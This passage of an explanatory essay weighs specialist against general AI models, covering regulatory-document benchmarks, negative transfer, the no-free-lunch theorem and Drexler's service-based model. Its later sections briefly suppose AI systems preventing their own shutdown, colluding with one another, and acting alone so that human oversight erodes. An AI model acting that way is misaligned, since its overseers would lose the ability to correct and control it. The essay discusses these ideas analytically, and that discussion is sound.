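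On rules against money laundering, RegGenome scored 16 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model it tested through a provider. RegGenome describes this as a relative gain of 38%, which implies scores of about 58 and 42. On cryptocurrency rules, it led by 21 points, with implied scores of about 50 and 29. RegGenome still made many mistakes on both sets of rules.

It also cost one-eightieth as much to run, and general models changed their answer to an identical question up to 100 times as often as it did. Consistency matters in regulatory work, where an auditor may need to reproduce a decision.

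Whether the lower running cost pays off depends on volume. If a specialist costs F to build and a general model costs c per document, the specialist becomes cheaper after

n = F / (c − c/80) ≈ 1.01 F/c documents.

If the specialist costs $20,000 to build and the general model costs one cent per document, the specialist becomes cheaper after about 2 million documents. A single graphics processor can run RegGenome on about 250,000 pages a day, so it would process 2 million one-page documents in just over a week. A firm with 10,000 documents a year would need about 200 years to recover the cost.

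Changing the categories would add to the cost, because the specialist might need new training. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop took a version trained on several sets of categories and tested it on a set it had never seen. It scored 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for an openly available general model without that training. Some of its skill carried over, but it still needed new labeled examples.

The white paper also describes a system that combines the two types of model. RegGenome identifies the relevant documents, a general model extracts the important passages, and RegGenome classifies them. This system processed 64% more money-laundering documents correctly than one built on the best general model alone. A mistake at any step can spoil the final result, so the gains from better decisions at two of the three steps accumulate.

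Independent evidence supports the accuracy claim more than the cost claim. In 2026, He and colleagues showed that training on the exact task can substantially improve a fairly small model. Li and colleagues had already found that small specialist models beat GPT-4 on tasks involving headlines and names. Neither study measured running costs. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer general models may have narrowed RegGenome's lead in accuracy.

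### Does the hypothesis hold?

The hypothesis predicts that specialist models will stay ahead where the data are unlike text or the model must be small, and that general models will lead elsewhere.

| Case | Data unlike text? | Small model needed? | Current leader | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex financial reasoning | No | No | General | Yes |
| Programming contests | No | No | General | Yes |
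| Clinical questions | No | No | Disputed | Unclear |
| Weather | Yes | No | Specialist | Yes, but no direct test |
| Proteins and chess | Yes | No | Specialist, on older evidence | Yes |
| Robot benchmarks without strict time limits | Yes | No | General, on most recent evidence | No |
| High-volume regulatory documents | No | Yes | Specialist | Yes |
| Financial headlines and names | No | No | Specialist in 2023 | No |

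The financial headlines and names do not fit this pattern, because the data were ordinary text and small specialists still won on accuracy as well as cost. A likely reason is that the right answer depends on a particular set of labels. Two firms may sort the same headline differently, and a general model needs instructions or examples to follow the right convention. This may also explain why RegGenome was more accurate as well as cheaper. Better instructions for general models could reduce the specialists' advantage, so it may not last.

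The robot results are a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because they suggest that a specialist trained on data unlike text keeps its advantage only until the developers of general models train on similar data. The same could happen in weather forecasting, since measurements of wind and pressure are plentiful. But a general model that can already run DeepMind's forecasting model as a tool would gain little from learning to forecast hurricanes itself, unless it could do so more accurately or at a lower cost.

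## Do these limits leave room for systems that stay narrow as they grow?

Interference can give narrow systems an advantage, especially when a model has to be small, but it does not stop developers from making those systems broader. The case for a future of narrow AI involves three separate claims:

- Developers can build strong narrow systems.
- Those systems can compete with general ones.
- They will stay narrow even if nobody enforces it.

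Strong narrow systems exist. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, starts from the observation that systems far less general than people had expected were enough to solve several "grand challenges" in AI, such as chess. A chess program can do well whether or not learning other tasks would have hurt it, so interference is not needed to explain these successes.

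Interference matters more to competition, because it can make a general model worse at a specialist's task. But it gives little support to the claim that systems will stay narrow, because a developer can accept some loss of performance in exchange for a more useful product, or avoid the loss by building a larger network.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI developers should pursue specialised systems instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Their argument has five main premises:

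1. **No free lunch.** No single learning algorithm works best on every problem, so an algorithm succeeds by fitting the problems it faces.
2. **Finite resources.** If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero.
3. **Negative transfer.** Tasks trained together can compete for capacity or produce conflicting gradients.
4. **Routing.** Developers who build models that send different inputs to different weights are acknowledging this limit.
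5. **AlphaFold.** DeepMind made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures by designing and training a system for that one task.

They conclude that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task. They also point to evolution and markets, where competition often rewards those best suited to a niche.

However, they make an exception for a general system that "internally recovers specialization" through routing or separate modules. Many of today's general models already do this, including the mixtures of experts described earlier. The argument therefore supports specialisation somewhere in the system, but not necessarily a narrow product.

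The goal they propose, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, isn't narrow either. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, and a system that did well on this measure would be unusually easy to broaden.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can be strong, but it does not show that breadth would have made it worse. Testing this would require training the same network with and without other tasks. Narrow systems in this field are still improving. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Isomorphic released IsoDDE, a drug design tool that the company says is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 for generating drug candidates.

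### What does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out?

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning compares algorithms by their average performance over all possible problems. Suppose an algorithm has to label each of four inputs 0 or 1, and in its training data the first two are labeled 1. There are four ways to label the other two, and the theorem counts them all equally. The table compares an algorithm that continues the pattern with one that reverses it.

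| True labels of the last two inputs | Correct answers when predicting 1, 1 | Correct answers when predicting 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both algorithms average one correct answer out of two, which is no better than guessing. They also get any given score the same number of times. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states the general result that, for any given level of error, all learning algorithms reach it in the same number of possible situations.

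Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the result for any two algorithms A and B as

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B).

Here d is the training data, Φ is the loss on inputs outside those data, and E is the average when all possible problems are equally likely.

This average includes so many patternless problems that sensible methods lose their advantage. Researchers often choose between algorithms by testing them on data held back from training. Wolpert, whose papers in the 1990s introduced the theorems, points out that choosing the algorithm with the worst test result would work just as well on average. He uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, though, and does not claim that it describes real problems.

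The theorem also gives specialists no advantage over generalists. If every possible way of matching proteins to shapes were equally likely, AlphaFold would do no better than guessing on proteins outside its training data. It succeeds because real proteins follow regular patterns. The success of general systems depends on whether different real tasks have enough in common for one learning method to work on all of them.

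Mathematicians have worked out how much structure it takes to escape the no-free-lunch theorem in optimization, where an algorithm searches for the input with the best value. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, discusses a sharper version for a limited set of equally likely problems. All search algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling which input has which value in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set.

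Such sets are rare. With four inputs and two possible values, there are 16 possible problems, which can form 65,535 non-empty sets. Only 31 of those sets are closed under permutation. Sets of practical problems also tend not to be closed. In a real landscape, neighboring points usually have similar heights, but shuffling the heights would put peaks next to valleys. A set of realistic landscapes would not include the shuffled map, so some search methods can do better than others on that set.

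Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real learning problems share a tendency toward simplicity. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Random data can almost never be compressed much. The chance that a program can shorten a random string of bits by 21 bits or more is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Real datasets are usually much more compressible.

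Neural networks seem to be biased toward simple patterns too. Goldblum and colleagues converted data tables, including records of airline delays, into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks learned the real labels better than random ones, although the data had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, was much more likely to generate simple number sequences than complex ones, and even language models with random weights showed some bias toward simplicity.

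Wolpert would not accept this as a refutation of the theorem. Real problems may not be equally likely, but that alone does not show which algorithm suits them. Wolpert argues that earlier attempts to refute the theorem using program length assumed a particular distribution of problems. Goldblum and colleagues also rely on an assumption about real data, but they support it with experiments. The success of similar networks with text, images and many other kinds of data is further evidence for it.

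The theorem is also a poor guide to negative transfer because it compares learning algorithms. A specialist and a generalist often use the same algorithm and differ only in their training data. In the one-weight example, the network failed when it had to learn two tasks, and adding a second weight solved the problem without changing the learning algorithm.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument when they use the theorem against definitions of AGI that require strong performance on every computable task. No finite system could meet that standard. But the tasks people want done are a tiny, highly structured subset of the computable tasks, so the theorem does not rule out one system handling them.

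### General or universal intelligence?

In December 2025, LeCun, a co-author of the specialisation paper, argued on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public dispute that followed between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues define as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he argued that a general system needs only an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and large AI models to be approximations of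 Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation.

Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain could in principle learn anything computable, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their example is chess, where even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is far weaker than a computer. Hassabis is more impressed that people could invent chess at all, along with science and passenger jets, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

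The two sides agree that finite systems have to specialise in some range of problems. They disagree about whether a system with a very wide range should be called general. That matters for defining AGI, but it does not settle how many useful tasks one model can learn. A model could fail at nearly all mathematically possible problems and still do most paid work.

Hassabis also gives a reason to expect that range to be wide. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said that most things in nature, from cells to planetary orbits, have a stable structure that a neural network might be able to learn. This is close to Goldblum and colleagues' argument about simplicity, though it does not show that one network could learn all of these things without interference.

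### Does a broad system have less to spend on each task?

The resource premise assumes that tasks share nothing and that the budget is fixed. Suppose each of 100 tasks needs 90 units of training on skills common to them all, such as understanding language, and 10 units on skills specific to it. Training 100 separate models takes 100 × (90 + 10) = 10,000 units, while training one joint model takes 90 + (100 × 10) = 1,090. If the tasks shared nothing, both approaches would take 10,000.

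Real tasks lie between these extremes, and some share less than one might expect. The multilingual scaling law, extrapolated to 100 languages, gave a saving of only 13% in training computation but a much larger saving in text, so the value of sharing also depends on which of the two is scarce.

A model's budget can grow with its breadth, because a general model can serve more users and earn more money. If training costs T and the model handles n requests, training adds T/n to the cost of each request. For a specialist that costs $1 million to train and handles 10 million requests, that is 10 cents per request. For a general model that costs $1 billion to train and handles 100 billion requests, it is 1 cent. The specialist is still cheaper overall if running it costs over 9 cents less per request.

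Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger case when the specialist and the general model have equal budgets. The specialist's developer can use whatever broad data help with its task, leave out the rest, and spend the savings on the task. If the developer chooses well, the specialist should do at least as well as the general model on that task. But the specialist may have had broad training too, so its advantage is not evidence that its abilities are narrow.

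They also argue that planning is easier for a specialist. Some planning problems are intractable in the worst case, and a system that handles only certain environments and goals can use their regularities to avoid those cases. This is a reason to doubt that one method can solve every planning problem efficiently. But a general model can learn the same regularities for each kind of problem, so a specialist's advantage would again depend on how much capacity and data are available.

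### Does negative transfer protect only small models?

A general model's developer can often remove a specialist's advantage by also training the general model on the specialist's data. On this view, much of what looks like negative transfer in large language models comes from how developers divide their time. A team that collects programming problems has less time to collect medical cases, so its model may fall behind in medicine even though the two subjects do not interfere in the network.

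A business that fine-tunes an openly available model for one task would then have little lasting advantage. Its data could make a general model just as good at that task, and the general model would be better at everything else. AI companies can also buy specialist businesses. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acquired Coefficient Bio, a start-up founded by former Genentech computational biology researchers, for about $400 million in April 2026.

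This is harder when the data are private or a task takes years of practical experience. Self-driving cars, for example, required more than a decade of work on algorithms and data. A company with such experience may prefer to keep it private and build its own system, which would protect its business even if there were no interference between tasks.

Interference could still be a reason to keep the smallest and cheapest models narrow, since they may have room to do one task well but not several. But as computation gets cheaper, even the cheapest models in common use will probably get larger. If they become large enough to do all the tasks that matter to their users well, limited capacity will no longer be a reason to specialise them.

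The evidence partly supports this prediction. Larger networks are usually less limited by capacity, and in the multilingual experiments with Qwen-3, only the smallest model showed a clear loss. General models have also overtaken specialized models in several fields, but small specialized models still do well at repetitive document work.

Large language models can still suffer negative transfer. MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, got worse at creative writing when its developers combined its specialists. OmniActor got worse at both robot and phone tasks when the two kinds of task shared all its weights. Size alone did not prevent these losses, though better designs and training methods can reduce them.

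A model's size is a poor measure of its spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that training a small model on a very large amount of text could leave it little room to learn more. If developers keep increasing both the amount of training data and the number of tasks, a model that is large by today's standards may still have no spare capacity. Memory, battery life and the need to react quickly can also limit the size of a model on a phone or robot. Interference may therefore continue to favor some narrow systems, though probably those with tight limits on size or cost rather than the most capable ones.

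### Drexler's network of services

Narrow systems also play a part in proposals for safer AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that he expected very advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translation, engineering design and scientific research, each doing limited tasks for people, rather than the single agent with its own broad goals that is commonly assumed. Writers on AI safety often call such services "tool AI".

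Drexler argued, in part, that separate systems can learn chemistry and customer relations in parallel, as specialists in a company do, because the two subjects have little to do with each other. He saw little reason to train one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks when transfer was difficult even between similar games, and cited the 2017 paper on Distral by Teh and colleagues. He also pointed out that mixtures of experts divide up work without anyone specifying how.

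Other parts of the case for narrow systems concern safety. A translation service's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, and acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown would not help it do so. Developers can also have different systems propose and criticize solutions, and limit the information each one receives. Drexler argued that differences in knowledge and roles would make it hard for such systems to conspire.

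A network of narrow services would itself be broad. A program could send each request to a suitable service, and other services could create new ones for unfamiliar tasks. Drexler calls such a system a form of general intelligence. Users might find it as capable as a single general model, even though no component could do everything.

Drexler's proposal was both a forecast and a recommendation. Slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe it as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The forecast has held up less well than the recommendation. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a follow-up written after the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged having expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

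Drexler still considered the services model a good description of how people use AI, because developers adapt general models to particular roles. The follow-up also maintains that powerful single agents would be riskier than equally capable systems made of task-focused parts. But it concedes that general agents may be easier to build than Drexler had thought, and that language models weakened the argument that broad ability is too complicated to put into one system.

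Critics of the services model argue that powerful services may be dangerous individually, while weaker ones may be hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Some work is hard to split into separate tasks. Writing a critique of someone's ideas, for example, requires keeping an overall impression of those ideas in mind while drawing on broad knowledge. If every service needs to reason and understand language, it may be more efficient to build those abilities once and share them.

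The argument for shared abilities relies on positive transfer, and the experiments partly support it. OmniActor did best when robot and phone tasks shared its early layers but not its later ones. A competitive system of services might therefore consist of a broad common model with small specialised parts, which would make the services less separate than they appear to users.

Competition could also weaken human oversight. If an AI adviser makes better decisions than a company's chief executive, the company may eventually let it act alone. A program that coordinates many services might need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans, which would make it resemble the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Defenders of his model reply that the coordinator could also consist of limited services, and that people could check important decisions without doing most of the work. It is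 still unclear whether such a system could keep up with a less restricted competitor.

### What would keep a system narrow?

Making a network larger does not broaden it if its data stay the same. A chess model trained only on chess games will not learn law, however many parameters it has. A model becomes broader when its developer adds other data, connects it to other systems or starts from a general model, and all of these can make a product more useful.

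Drexler does not rely on interference to keep a whole system narrow, and neither do Goldfeder and colleagues. Goldfeder and colleagues use interference to explain why separate parts should perform better, but they support combining those parts. In high-stakes fields such as medicine and science, they want developers to build the strongest specialists available and combine them where necessary. Drexler once relied partly on the difficulty of transfer, but the case for task-focused systems now rests more on their safety and on developers choosing to build them.

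Recent technical work also narrows AI systems deliberately. Michaud and colleagues removed parts of a trained network, and Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data. These methods would not be necessary if interference reliably kept unwanted abilities out of a model. They can make a system narrower, but they do not stop someone else from training it further.

Such limits may even become easier to undo as a system grows, since Marosi and Antal's models learned a withheld skill faster the further they had progressed on other data. A model trained only on one domain would have less general knowledge to build on, but its developer could replace it with a broader model.

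Narrow training is also no guarantee of narrow effects: Abro and Tahir found that fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakened models' safety training.

A system can have broad knowledge but a narrow job. Drexler's example is a translator, which may need to know about medicine, law and history to translate well but still has only one task. Interference affects how well one network can learn all those subjects, but it does not determine what the translator is allowed to do. A developer could limit its tools, its access to information and the requests it accepts.

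Such limits can apply to systems of any size, but someone has to maintain them. If services can call on one another, the limits also have to cover the combined system. Drexler warned that services designed for limited tasks could interact so that together they behave like an agent, and that people could use advanced services to build dangerous general agents.
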